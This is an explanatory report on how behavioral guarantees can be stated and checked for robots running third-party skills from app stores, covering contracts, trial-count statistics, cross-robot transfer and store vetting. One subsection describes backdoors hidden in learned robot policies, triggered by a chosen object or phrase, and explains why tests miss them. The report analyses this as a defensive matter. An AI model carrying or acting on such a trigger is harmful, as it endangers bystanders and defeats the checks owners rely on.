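# Behavioral guarantees for robots built from third-party skill modules

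## Robots that gain abilities from installed skills

A skill module, or skill, is an installable unit that gives a robot an ability and is developed separately from the robot. Skills range from performing a dance to fetching an object from another room. For most of the history of robotics, a robot did what its maker, or an engineer the buyer hired, had programmed it to do. Since December 2025, several companies have opened skill stores, catalogues from which owners pick abilities for their robots much as they pick apps for their phones. In some stores, people with no connection to the robot's maker can offer skills they have developed.

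Outside programmers could already extend robots before that. The Chinese robot maker 宇树科技 (Unitree), in its prospectus *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), defines "secondary development" as extending an existing robot through its open programming interfaces, development kits or underlying frameworks, instead of building a system from scratch. This work requires a programmer, but a store packages the result so that people who cannot program can install it with a click. As a result, the person installing a skill usually has no way to judge what it contains.

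The companies compare these robots to phones. The comparison describes installation well enough, but it fits the consequences of a fault less well, because a faulty skill can move a heavy machine in a room with people in it, whereas a faulty budgeting app shows a wrong number.

### What a skill contains

The simplest skills are recorded motions. Liao (2025), in *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing of World's First Humanoid Robot*, described a routine named Bruce Lee, from the opening of Unitree's store, that uses motion-capture data to reproduce a sequence of martial-arts moves on the company's G1 humanoid. A recording specifies the motion, but the robot may not reproduce it exactly. Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot with a movable head and two antennas from the AI company Hugging Face, has an app named Marionette that lets the owner move the head by hand and have the robot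 repeat the movement. Geerling, in *Testing Reachy Mini*, tried this and found the playback "a bit... off".

Other skills are ordinary program code. Hugging Face's *Building & Publishing Apps*, the documentation for Reachy Mini, contains a complete example in a few dozen lines of Python. A loop computes a new position for the head and antennas up to fifty times a second, swinging the head 30 degrees to either side in a five-second cycle, until the robot's base software sends a stop signal. A programmer can work out what such a skill will do by reading its code.

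Nobody can do that with a learned policy, a neural network trained to turn sensor readings into movements. A common kind is the vision-language-action model, which Unitree (宇树科技) defines as mapping what the robot perceives and an instruction in words directly to control commands. A skill for picking up a bottle is a typical example. Its developer can offer test results, which are useful but cover only the tasks tested. In a technical report on its own system, LimX Dynamics, a robot maker in Shenzhen, compared success rates on three tasks and found that further training improved on plain imitation of demonstrations in all three.

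A skill can also consist mainly of text. Many robots now have a planner, often a language model, that decides which skill to use and when, and written instructions change those decisions without adding new movements. A receptionist skill might be a page of instructions to approach a visitor, ask who they came to see and announce their arrival. The software company OpenMind takes a similar approach in its robot operating system, OM1, where developers define models, behaviors and task logic in lightweight configuration files, according to Robotics and Automation News.

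An ability can also run on someone else's computer. For example, a talking app for Reachy Mini can send microphone audio to a language model hosted by another company, and Hugging Face recommends a settings page where the owner enters the access key or server address. The company hosting the model can change the robot's conversation overnight without installing anything on the robot.

Real skills mix these forms, and the maker of a skill may not see where one turns into another. At a LimX event in November 2026, a volunteer filmed a ten-odd-second dance. *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that LimX's software took five to seven minutes to turn the recording into a trained skill by extracting the motion and training on it, after which a humanoid performed the dance.

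### From a request to a motor command

At the same event, on 30 November 2026, LimX opened its own store with a demonstration that used every part of such a system. Zhang Wei, the company's founder, told Oli, a full-size humanoid, to hand over the water on the table. The technology outlet 智东西 reported in *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026) that Oli could not do this until Zhang added a grasping skill through the store, after which it picked up the water and handed it over. 快科技 reported that nobody controlled the robot remotely.

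LimX Dynamics announced COSA, the software that joins these steps, in *LimX COSA, the First-of-Its Kind Agentic OS for Humanoid Robots* (2026). COSA has three layers. Zhang's words go to the top layer, the planner, where language models, vision-language models and a world model (which predicts how a scene will change) handle reasoning, memory and skill management. Before the installation, the planner presumably had no skill that matched the request.

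The call a planner sends to a skill can be very short. In DimOS, a software framework for running robots with language-model agents, a call can consist of a skill's name, "relative_move", and a single value, "forward=0.5". A person can type the same kind of call by hand, or type "explore the room" and let the agent choose the calls.

In Oli, the skills are vision-language-action models that occupy the middle layer, according to Humanoid.guide, a catalogue of humanoid robots. A skill takes in the scene and the instruction and generates motion for the whole body. The bottom layer keeps the robot upright and turns that motion into motor commands, but the robot reproduces the motion only approximately. LimX Dynamics reports that its controller cut the average error in joint angles by about 55% and the average error in joint position by about 7% compared with SONIC, a method that other researchers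 published in 2025. Despite this improvement, the robot's movement still differs from the motion the skill generates. A skill developer therefore can't guarantee an exact movement without depending on control software that another company wrote.

Several parties therefore shape a single reach for a cup. The user supplied the words. The platform maker wrote the planner and the balance layer, and the skill developer wrote or trained the part between those two. The platform maker is the company that makes the robot and its base software and decides what skills may control. In Shenzhen, LimX may have been the skill developer too, since neither 智东西 nor 快科技 names an outside one, but a skill store is meant to let other developers fill that role.

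Two other parties affect the robot's behaviour without writing any of its software. The store lists the skill, perhaps after checking it. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the robot to work in a particular place and chooses which skills to install together. The operator is often also the user in a private home, but rarely in a hospital or a warehouse, where people near the robot may never have agreed to its use. Which of these parties is liable for an injury is a separate and difficult legal question.

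Reachy Mini has a simpler arrangement, in which Hugging Face allows only one app to run at a time. The owner starts an app from a dashboard, and a background program launches it and connects it to the robot. The app then sets the position of the head directly. When the app ends, the robot returns to its default position. Running one app at a time avoids most of the problems of skills acting at once, and it suits a robot that sits on a desk. It would not work for a robot that has to carry something and avoid people while it walks, unless one developer wrote both abilities as a single skill.

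### The stores and what they offered at launch

Industrial robots had third-party add-ons earlier, in a narrower market. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms, runs an approval programme for them. The forerunners for humanoids were tools for creating motions. eHangzhou's *Humanoid robots get an app store, lowering barrier to play, creativity* mentions one such tool, Link Craft, a free no-code platform that the Chinese company AgiBot introduced in October 2025.

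Unitree announced the public beta of its store on 13 December 2025. Users could download motions to a robot through a phone app, upload motions they had trained themselves, and exchange training data from real robots. Press reports disagree on how much the store contained. eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World's First Robot App Store* (2025) reported 237 applications on a platform with more than 1,200 developers, and gave shares of 38% for logistics and warehousing, 29% for industrial manufacturing and 17% for service robots. Liao counted three actions in the demonstration materials on Unitree's website: Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee.

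The smaller number is much more believable. eWeek names no source for its count, and its article contradicts itself by describing most of the apps as entertainment while saying that 84% are for warehouses, factories and services. TechRadar's *Now there's a robot app store because we all want our bots* also found just a few collections in the beta, and called the store mostly a repository of models or routines for tasks and movements. The larger number may include projects that developers had only registered or planned, and it is not reliable evidence that several hundred working industrial skills existed in 2025.

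Unitree officially opened the platform as UniStore on 7 May 2026, five months after the beta. CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* lists dancing, boxing and striding among the actions that Unitree had made available, all for the G1, so the named offerings were still body movements.

OpenMind's store was live by the end of January 2026, when El.kz published *Robots are beginning to learn new skills through apps* (2026). OpenMind sells software, not robots, and its store supported machines from ten manufacturers, whereas Unitree and LimX each run a store for their own robots. OpenMind's launch catalogue held five apps for autonomous movement, social behavior and privacy, all built by its own team, though Robotics and Automation News also reported a community of more than 1,000 developers. In *Another App Store For Robots Launches, Will Have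 'Thousands Of Apps'*, Koetsier mentions home sentries, companions and selfie assistants, and notes the absence of dishwashing and laundry. Jan Liphardt, OpenMind's founder, expects thousands of apps in time, with skills that include nursing and home safety.

Reachy Mini, the least powerful of these robots, has the largest catalogue. Its store held around 200 apps when Hugging Face formally launched it on 6 May 2026, according to Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store*. They included baby monitors, cooking assistants and a tracker that alerts people who get distracted from their work. About 10,000 of the robots, priced at $299 to $449, had been delivered or were on the way. Anyone can add an app. Clément Delangue, the chief executive, built an office receptionist app in under two hours, and the company offers an AI agent that generates and refines apps on request. Its documentation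 includes written guides for such agents. A skill's developer may therefore be someone who described what they wanted and never read the code, which affects how far a developer's assurances about the skill can be trusted.

LimX's store is the newest, and its launch demonstration came closest to useful work. 金融界 reported that the water-fetching skill took about a minute to deploy after purchase, and described the aim as splitting a robot's abilities into units that customers can reuse and trade (*让飞轮转起来！逐际动力LIMX DAY 2026发布技能商城、技能工坊与X-World生态基金*, 2026). The company's development tools support several body types, from two-legged humanoids to a pair of arms on a wheeled base, and one skill can be distributed to many robots. 快科技 wrote that a skill goes on sale once it is fully developed and has passed verification, but did not explain what the verification consists of.

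Most of what consumers can install so far is movements and simple apps. LimX's founder, Zhang Wei, says in Gasgoo's *LimX Dynamics' Zhang Wei* (2026) that humanoids mostly give demonstrations, greet guests and do simple transport work, and that they still need attendants, one with a remote control and two more to lift the robot on and off its stand. LimX now proposes to measure a robot by the hours it works times the wage for the job, minus the wages of the people who look after it. This measure makes commercial sense, but it also rewards a company for removing the attendant, who is currently the person best placed to stop a robot when a skill goes wrong.

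### Three skills in a care home

Suppose a care home buys a humanoid to bring drinks and small belongings to its residents. The robot can walk, keep its balance and follow spoken requests. The home installs three more skills from a store, each by a different developer. The tray-carrying skill is a learned policy. The skill for giving way to people is program code that slows, stops or redirects the robot when somebody comes near. The object-fetching skill combines a learned policy for grasping with written instructions that help the planner decide where to look. None of the launch catalogues contained such a set, but each skill is a modest step beyond what LimX showed in November.

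Each party knows only part of what is needed to guarantee this robot's behavior. The tray developer can report how often cups spilled in tests, but only for the floors and cups tested. The developer of the skill for giving way can state the distance at which the robot reacts to a person, and the fetching developer can state how often the robot brings the right object. The platform maker knows the strength of the motors and the limits of the balance layer, but it designed the robot without having seen these skills. The store may have examined each skill, though probably not the three together. Only the care home sees the whole robot working in its corridors, but it is the least able to inspect the software. A resident with a walking frame who turns a corner as the robot approaches with hot tea depends on all of these parties.

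## What a behavioral guarantee states

A behavioral guarantee has four parts: a property (what the robot will or will not do), the conditions under which the property holds, a strength (always, or all but once in so many attempts), and a person or organisation that answers for it. For the tray-carrying skill, a full guarantee could state that with a load under 3 kg on a level floor, the tray tilts by 5 degrees or more on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips, with 95% confidence from tests, and that the developer pays for the damage if the rate is higher. If the developer told the care home only that the robot carries drinks safely, nobody could hold the developer to it, because the claim leaves open what counts as safe, on which floors, how often, and who pays after a spill.

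Leaving out part of a guarantee usually shifts risk to the buyer. If the guarantee does not state its conditions, the developer can blame an accident on the corridor where it happened. One successful demonstration is also enough to support the claim if the guarantee does not state how strong it is.

### Five meanings of the word

A store listing that reads "guaranteed safe" could refer to any of five things, and they fail in different ways.

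A mathematical proof covers every case in a model of the robot. For example, a programmer could describe the give-way skill in formal logic and prove that it sends a stop command whenever the distance reading falls below one metre. The proof would cover readings that nobody tested, but it would not help if the sensor missed a glass door. Proofs are also hard to obtain for learned policies from outside developers. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) notes that vendors often supply only a sealed program or a remote service that takes in observations and returns actions, which rules out methods that examine the network itself.

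A statistical bound needs no such access. An evaluator runs the skill many times, counts the failures and calculates how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. Evaluators can use both approaches on one robot. *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020) proposes choosing a method for each module, with software testing for those whose internals nobody can inspect.

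A limit that the robot enforces does not depend on what the skill's developer knew or tested. If the base software caps the arm's speed at half a metre per second, a badly trained policy can't exceed that speed, provided the enforcement works. Such limits only help with things the robot can measure and act on in time, so they can control speed but mostly can't prevent spilled tea.

A seller's warranty states what the seller will do after a failure, such as give a refund or make a repair. A skill that often spills can still come with a generous refund policy, since the seller may have included the refunds in the price. A certification mark means that an outside body checked a product against a standard, and its value depends on what the standard covers and which version of the product the body examined. A care home manager who reads "guaranteed safe" probably imagines something like a proof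 or an enforced limit, but the seller may be offering only a refund.

### Safety, the task, and what the user meant

Guarantees can also cover very different kinds of properties. Physical safety is the easiest to write down, because contact force, arm speed and distance to a person all have units and can be measured at every moment.

A guarantee that the robot will do its task is harder to state, because somebody has to decide what counts as success. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands that learn to handle objects and found 98 that state a success criterion, no two of them the same. One paper required the hand to hold an object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds. Another accepted half a second in simulation. A developer could truthfully report a much higher success rate under the second criterion.

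Safety and task success also need separate numbers. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for testing policies before deployment, passes a policy only if it causes no collisions, grasps successfully in at least 92% of attempts, and meets three other thresholds. GS and colleagues tested a policy on a simulated four-legged robot, which broke its safety limit in 97.5% of 10,000 runs. When they added 5% noise to the sensor readings, task failures rose from 16% to 86% and safety violations fell to zero, apparently because the robot now failed too early to do anything unsafe. A seller could advertise the second result as a perfect safety record. To prevent this, GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the robot either misses the goal or breaks the limit.

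The hardest property to write down is that the robot does what the user meant. Suppose a resident asks for tea. The robot keeps the tray level, touches nobody and puts the cup on the resident's table, so it has met the safety and task requirements. But the resident has fallen asleep, or a nurse has ruled out hot drinks that day. The developer can't write a rule for every such situation. Rules that suit one resident will also annoy another, and the developer has never met the residents to learn which rules suit whom.

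A sensor also can't measure an intention. A milder version of this problem arises with ordinary tasks. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot told to wash a cup. Flawless washing motions don't establish that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable test. The only test for an intention is the person's own judgment, usually after the event.

Engineers and bystanders can disagree about which intention matters. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, reported that engineers described the robot as functioning "as intended". If its task was to kick, it presumably did so correctly, but nobody wanted it to kick a child.

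A planner built on a language model can often work out what people mean, and might well check whether the resident is awake. That would make the robot more useful, but it doesn't give anyone a definite statement they could guarantee. The developer could instead promise an approval rate, such as residents being satisfied with 95% of deliveries. This is measurable and probably the best available substitute, although a polite or confused resident may approve of a delivery that a nurse would have stopped.

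### The tray skill as a contract

Engineers have a standard way to write the property and the conditions together, called a contract. It is a pair, C = (A, G), where A is what the module assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A module satisfies the contract if A ⇒ G, meaning that G is true whenever A is, as *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) puts it. For the tray skill:

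- A: the load is under 3 kg and the floor is level.
- G: the tray tilts by less than 5 degrees.

With 2 kg on a level floor, a tilt of 7 degrees breaks this contract. With 4 kg, neither that tilt nor dropping the tray breaks it. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) counts any state outside the assumptions as satisfying the contract, because the guarantee applies only if the assumptions hold. A developer can therefore make a contract easier to keep by adding assumptions. A contract that assumes an empty tray and a stationary robot is almost impossible to break, so a buyer should read the assumptions (A) before the guarantee (G).

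The example should also define "level" with a number, since real floors slope a little. The developer chose to limit tilt because a sensor can measure it, but the care home wants to prevent spills, and keeping tilt under 5 degrees doesn't ensure that. A full cup can spill on a level tray if the robot brakes hard.

After a spill, someone also has to find out whether A held. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) describes a way to generate monitors from contracts for modules in the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. To save computation, the monitors check only the guarantees, so they can't distinguish a broken guarantee from a broken assumption. The researchers accept this because they check beforehand that each module's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the modules that feed it. That check can't cover what a care worker puts on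 a tray, because no module guarantees it. A weight sensor under the tray would often show whether A held.

A behavioral guarantee must also state how reliably the guarantee G holds when the assumptions A are met, and who is responsible for it. A learned policy may occasionally tilt the tray too far for no apparent reason, so its developer has to state a failure rate measured in tests.

### What a run of clean trials supports

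Suppose an evaluator makes n trips with the tray, within the contract's assumptions, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trips are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The evaluator can rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

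*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that never appeared in a trial. It dates the calculation's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

By this rule, 3,000 trips without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. At two minutes per trip, that is 100 hours of testing, which is feasible for a serious developer. Testing can continue after a failure, but it then takes more trials. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate of at most 5%, with 90% confidence, takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 306 with ten. A rate below 1 in 1,000 may also be a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A robot that makes 40 trips a day reaches 1,000 trips in 25 days, so a rate just under 1 in 1,000 still allows roughly one bad tilt a month.

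Testing takes far more trials once skills share a robot. Fifty skills form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, and testing each pair as thoroughly as a single skill takes 1,225 × 3,000 = 3,675,000 trials. At two minutes per trial, one robot would need about 14 years of continuous testing. Each bound would still have a 5% chance of error, so if every pair failed slightly more often than 1 in 1,000, about 61 pairs would pass by luck. Being 95% confident about all the pairs at once takes roughly 10,100 failure-free trials per pair, or more than 12 million in total.

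A store that tries to save effort by spreading 3,000 trials at random over all the pairs could miss a pair that always fails. If no trial failed, the result would put the average failure rate below 1 in 1,000. But a single pair that failed every time would add only 1 in 1,225 to that average, and there is about a 9% chance that none of the 3,000 trials would include it. The realistic way to reduce the number of trials is to show that certain skills cannot affect each other, which requires reasoning about their contracts.

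Sequences have a similar problem. If fetching a drink takes ten steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time independently of the others, all ten succeed with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. About one request in ten fails, even though every developer can truthfully claim 99%. To get the whole request to 99%, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time, and showing that takes around 3,000 trials per step without a failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, has the planner estimate each sequence's probability of success and choose the sequence with the highest. This should help if the estimates are good.

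The guarantee depends on the trials being independent and coming from the same conditions as later use. An evaluator can make trials independent in a simulator, as GS and colleagues did by starting every run from a fresh random state. Real trials tend to share a setup or an operator, as Gao and colleagues note. Three thousand trips down one corridor with one cup are good evidence about that corridor and cup, but as evidence about a different building they are closer to a single trial.

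A failure count can stop being valid when conditions change. In the same four-legged simulation, GS and colleagues tested another policy that failed in only 0.8% of 10,000 runs, well below their 5% threshold. With 5% random noise on the sensors, it failed in 92% of runs, but with 6% noise of a different, bounded kind, it failed in only 3.1%. A condition such as "tolerates some sensor noise" is therefore too vague, and the developer has to specify the kind and amount of noise.

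### How many trials researchers run

Published tests of learned policies use far fewer than 3,000 trials per task. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, write that practical constraints often limit evaluations to 10 to 60 trials. Only 70 of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey give a trial count. Among those that give one for each real-world task or condition, the most common count is 10 and the median is 15. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty from 10 trials at about 30 percentage points either way when a policy succeeds around half the time. It recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the uncertainty to about 10 points either way.

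*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, is one of the most careful evaluations so far. The team ran 1,800 real-world trials in random order and compared policies blind. Even so, each combination of task, policy and condition got only 50 real-world trials, plus 200 in simulation. Success rates dropped on most tasks when the team changed the conditions.

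The table gives the bound each count would support if every trial had succeeded, which was generally not the case.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Where a count of this size occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | Most common count per task or condition in Abuelsamen |
| 50 | 5.8% | Toyota's real-world trials, per task, policy and condition |
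| 200 | 1.5% | Toyota's simulated trials, per task, policy and condition |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | The tray skill's target |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Simulated runs per condition in GS and colleagues |

Researchers mostly want to know which of two policies is better, which takes fewer trials than showing that failures are rare. The Toyota team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, because differences between policies are easiest to detect there. Snyder and colleagues developed a test that lets an evaluator stop as soon as the evidence favors one policy. On existing data from more than 4,500 hardware trials, it reduced the number of trials needed by up to 70% compared with fixing the number in advance. A store could use this test to check whether an update improves on the old version, but a buyer of the tray skill needs to know how often it fails, which a comparison doesn't show.

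Simulation can supply the missing trials if someone corrects for its errors. The method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to calculate a confidence interval for real performance. The real trials are essential because simulated results can be far from real ones. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. An equally large overestimate would be dangerous. The method also assumes that the real test environments are a random sample of those where the robot will be used, so it can't correct for testing in unrepresentative buildings.

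### A dance beside a laid table

A humanoid robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, sent food and cutlery flying during a dance, and employees had to restrain it. Employees said somebody had ordered a high-energy routine by accident, according to ABC7's *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). Haidilao said the routine was preprogrammed and the robot was not malfunctioning, but was closer to a table than usual, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). Both explanations can be true, and neither involves a fault in the routine itself.

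Suppose the developer of such a dance had tested it 3,000 times in an open hall without the robot hitting anything. If the guarantee specified two metres of clear space, the developer kept the guarantee and the restaurant broke its condition. If the guarantee left out the clear space because the hall always had it, the claim was much too broad, however many trials supported it. Features of the test setting that never varied are the easiest to leave out of the conditions, and they often matter most later.

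Neither version protects the diners, who want to know the robot won't hit their table. To protect them, someone must be responsible for making sure the space is clear, as well as for the dance. The restaurant is the obvious candidate because it chose where the robot stood, but the platform maker could also have the robot check the space before it starts.

### A policy moved to another robot

Since some stores serve several kinds of robot, skills will often run on hardware their developers never tested. *PointPilot* (2026) tests this in simulation. X-VLA, a vision-language-action policy, grabbed a roller in 100 of 100 trials on a two-armed robot called ALOHA, which by the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below 3%. On ARX and Piper, two robots it was not trained on, the same policy succeeded in 79% and 21% of trials, so the 3% bound holds only for ALOHA.

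Some transfers fail so badly that any buyer would notice. In *LAP* (2026), several leading policies produced no meaningful motion on unfamiliar robots. The ARX result is more worrying in a store, because a buyer who tried the skill three times would have about a 50% chance of seeing it succeed every time.

Newer methods lose less performance on unfamiliar hardware. *Cloak* (2026) hides the robot's hand from the policy's wrist camera, so a new hand changes the policy's input less. Its task progress fell from 88.0% to 81.8% on an unfamiliar hand, while a comparable policy without the masking fell from 89.3% to 54.4%. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) reports an average success rate of 80.2% on five unfamiliar arms in simulation, where earlier methods had reached at most 33.0%. Progress is fast and the gap may well close further, but a loss of even six percentage points is very large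 for a guarantee of 1 failure in 1,000.

The conditions should therefore specify the robot model, its hand and the version of its control software. When a learned policy is installed on a different model, its earlier trials don't count toward the guarantee. A guarantee for program code can be easier to re-establish. If the proof for the giving-way skill assumes a certain sensor range and stopping distance, an engineer can measure both on the new robot in an afternoon.

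## Checking a skill before release and after each update

A guarantee limited to a certain robot, hand and software version protects the buyer only if somebody checks those details before the skill runs. Vetting means checking a skill before a store offers it or an owner installs it, and again whenever the skill changes. A thorough store would identify the developer, read the skill's manifest (the file that lists its functions, requirements and requested permissions), inspect the skill's contents, run it in simulation, try it on a real robot, and release it to a few owners before offering it to everyone. No robot store seems to have published rules that cover all six steps.

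Jan Liphardt of OpenMind argued in Fortune (2025) that people trust an Uber driver because of ratings and a teacher because a school district vetted them, but "None of this exists yet for robots." OpenMind opened its own store a few months later.

### The developer and the manifest

Doosan Robotics, a South Korean maker of robot arms, gives one of the fuller public accounts of how a developer joins a store. According to its guide, *Preparation steps before releasing the module*, a developer creates an account with a name, an address and an email address, then enters a code that the store emails them. The code proves that the developer controls the mailbox. A true name and address would help an injured customer find the developer, but the guide describes no check of either.

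Knowing who the developer is remains useful. A store can remove everything a careless developer has published, and a developer with a reputation to lose has a reason to test. But if an AI agent wrote the skill, the developer's identity is weak evidence of competence.

Doosan's store fills in part of a module's listing from its manifest. The guide's example manifest, for a module that stacks goods on pallets, has eight entries: two names, a type, a version, the version of the development kit, an icon and two package files. None of them limits what the module may do with the arm. The developer ticks the compatible robot models on a separate form.

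*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much fuller declaration. In its software architecture, one planner controls the robot and installable modules supply the robot's abilities. Each module has five parts, E = (C, S, M, P, D). The table shows these parts for the tray-carrying skill.

| Part | Example for the tray skill | How someone could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C: capabilities | "Carries a tray" | Trials |
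| S: skills, with their inputs and outputs | Takes a destination, returns "arrived" or "failed" | A program can check the format, but only trials show whether "arrived" is true |
| M: models and tools, if any | The trained network | A program can confirm that the file is there and loads |
| P: permissions | Camera, arms and legs, but no network | The robot can refuse everything else |
| D: dependencies and other metadata | Version 1.2, needs a certain version of the balance software | A program can compare this with what the robot has installed |

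The manifest holds the module's identity and version, its declared capabilities, its dependencies, its interfaces and the resources it requires. Qin and colleagues write that this lets the robot's software validate a module "without inspecting its internal logic", but their tools confirm only that the metadata is well formed, that the dependencies are consistent and that the parts the planner will call exist. A tray skill that throws the tray could still pass these checks. The researchers acknowledge something close to this when they report that all 100 attempts to load a new module into a running system succeeded, which was the only possible result because the registry always accepts a well-formed module.

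A declaration is evidence only if something checks it. Permissions meet this standard well in AEROS, where declaring a permission doesn't grant it. The robot's software decides what each module may use and can block a skill that tries to use a motor it never declared, so a false declaration mostly causes trouble for the developer. But an honest declaration that a skill needs to move the arms doesn't show how well it moves them. Someone also has to judge whether the requested permissions make sense, since a dance has no obvious need for the microphone.

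A program cannot confirm a declared capability such as "carries a tray" by reading the declaration, so the claim's reliability depends entirely on the trials that support it.

### Looking inside the skill

A recorded motion is the easiest kind of skill to inspect from its contents. A 20-second motion at 50 frames per second, for a robot with 30 joints, consists of 30,000 joint angles. A program can compare each angle with the joint's limits. It can also calculate speeds. For example, an elbow that turns 0.1 radians between two frames is moving at 0.1 × 50 = 5 radians per second. From the angles and the robot's dimensions, the program can calculate how far the hands reach, and so how much clear space the motion needs. A store could print that distance on the listing, which would have been useful to the restaurant in Cupertino whose robot hit the tableware while dancing.

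The calculation needs a safety margin because the balance software reproduces a recording only approximately. The calculation also can't determine whether anyone will be standing in that space.

Simple program code can be almost as transparent. In Hugging Face's example app for Reachy Mini, the head's angle at time t is 30 × sin(2π × 0.2t) degrees. A reviewer can calculate from this, without switching the robot on, that the head's highest speed is 30 × 2π × 0.2, or about 38 degrees per second.

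Most useful skills are hard to check by reading their code because their commands depend on camera images, timers or replies from a server. Computability theory shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever send a particular command. Reviewers can still look for specific problems, such as a speed with no upper limit, or code that downloads more code after installation. They also have to consider the other software installed with the skill. Apps on the wireless Reachy Mini share one software environment, so installing a second app could replace a library that a reviewer had already checked for the first.

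Inspecting a learned policy reveals little about how it will behave. An inspector can confirm that the network accepts the right camera images and produces commands for the right number of joints, and can sometimes confirm that the commands stay within a fixed range. But the inspector can't tell from the network's weights what it will do in a scene nobody has tested. There may be billions of weights, and no single one corresponds to slowing down for a resident with a walking frame. Engineers can prove some properties of small networks, such as a maximum output for a given range of inputs. But to prove that even a small network slows the robot down for a walking frame, they would have to specify in terms of pixels which images contain one, and nobody knows how to do that. The evidence about a learned policy's behavior therefore has to come mostly from running it.

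Anyone can read a skill's written instructions, but their effect depends on the planner that follows them and on any other instructions it has been given. A reviewer therefore needs to test them with the same planner the customer will use. If part of the skill runs on another company's server, the reviewer may be unable to inspect that part.

### Triggers that ordinary tests miss

A learned policy can also contain a backdoor, which is behavior that somebody put there on purpose to be set off by a trigger. The policy acts normally until a particular object appears on camera or someone says a particular phrase, and then it does something else. Security researchers have demonstrated backdoors in many kinds of neural network.

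Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor because they rarely include its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a pattern that appears by chance on 1 trip in 100,000. The chance that 3,000 test trips include it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3,000, or about 3%. If the pattern never appears by chance, running more trips doesn't help.

The statistical bound from those trips doesn't help either, because an attacker who chooses when to show the robot the trigger can make later use differ from the tests. A tester might catch a clumsy backdoor by placing odd objects in the scene, but nobody can try every object. Records of who trained the policy and on what data are probably better protection, and so are enforced limits on speed and force.

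### Simulation, a real robot and the first few customers

Simulation lets a store test a skill in situations that would be expensive or dangerous to arrange physically. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated test environment, that runs a skill first on its normal tasks, then with noise, delays and failed tools, and finally against the limits of its permissions. For the tray skill, a sandbox could drop camera frames while the robot turns a corner. Its results for tea would be less convincing, because a simulator has to model the liquid, the cup and the robot's vibrations accurately to predict a spill.

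Trials on a real robot expose those errors and show whether the skill keeps up with real motors and sensors. However, they are slow, and the store's test room is only one environment.

A limited release gathers evidence faster. If 50 customers install the tray skill and each robot makes 40 trips a day, the developer gets data from 2,000 trips a day in 50 buildings. A skill that fails once in 1,000 trips would fail about twice a day, and the chance of a day with no failures would be 0.999^2,000, or about 14%. The developer would therefore learn of most such faults within a day or two, if somebody notices and reports them.

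The drawback is that customers and the people around them are the test subjects. This might be acceptable for a skill that sometimes brings the wrong cup, but it is much harder to justify for one that might knock over a resident. The earlier steps therefore have to rule out serious injuries.

### What UR+ approval covers

Of the robot makers that describe their vetting publicly, Universal Robots appears to do the most. Its UR+ programme covers grippers, cameras and software that other companies make for its robot arms. *Becoming a UR+ Partner* describes a process that starts before the product exists. The partner and a regional manager first agree on the design, intended uses and business model. The partner then develops the product and its electrical, mechanical and software connections to the arm, with support from Universal Robots' consultants.

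Next, Universal Robots' engineers test the product. They examine the mechanics, electronics, software and documentation, and may send the product back several times. A product that passes gets a Test Completion Report. The partner can then list the product on Universal Robots' marketplace and use the "UR+ Approved" logo.

The approval is good evidence that the product works with the arm, because the testers built the arm and had no part in writing the add-on's software. Universal Robots' *UR+ Partner Program* lists fast setup, flexible deployment, easy programming, collaborative safety and reliability as the basis for the company's tests, so the approval may be evidence of more than compatibility.

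But neither description gives a pass mark or a number of trials, so a buyer can't turn "reliability" into a failure rate. Neither mentions new tests after an update, or tests of two approved products on the same arm. The engineers can't know what each customer will do with the product. They might approve a gripper that a customer then uses to hold a knife, and the approval would be little evidence that this is safe. Universal Robots isn't a neutral judge, since a larger catalogue helps it sell arms, although it would also suffer if an approved product hurt someone.

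This process suits industrial equipment that takes months to develop, but it would be hard to apply to a store where a developer can finish an app in two hours.

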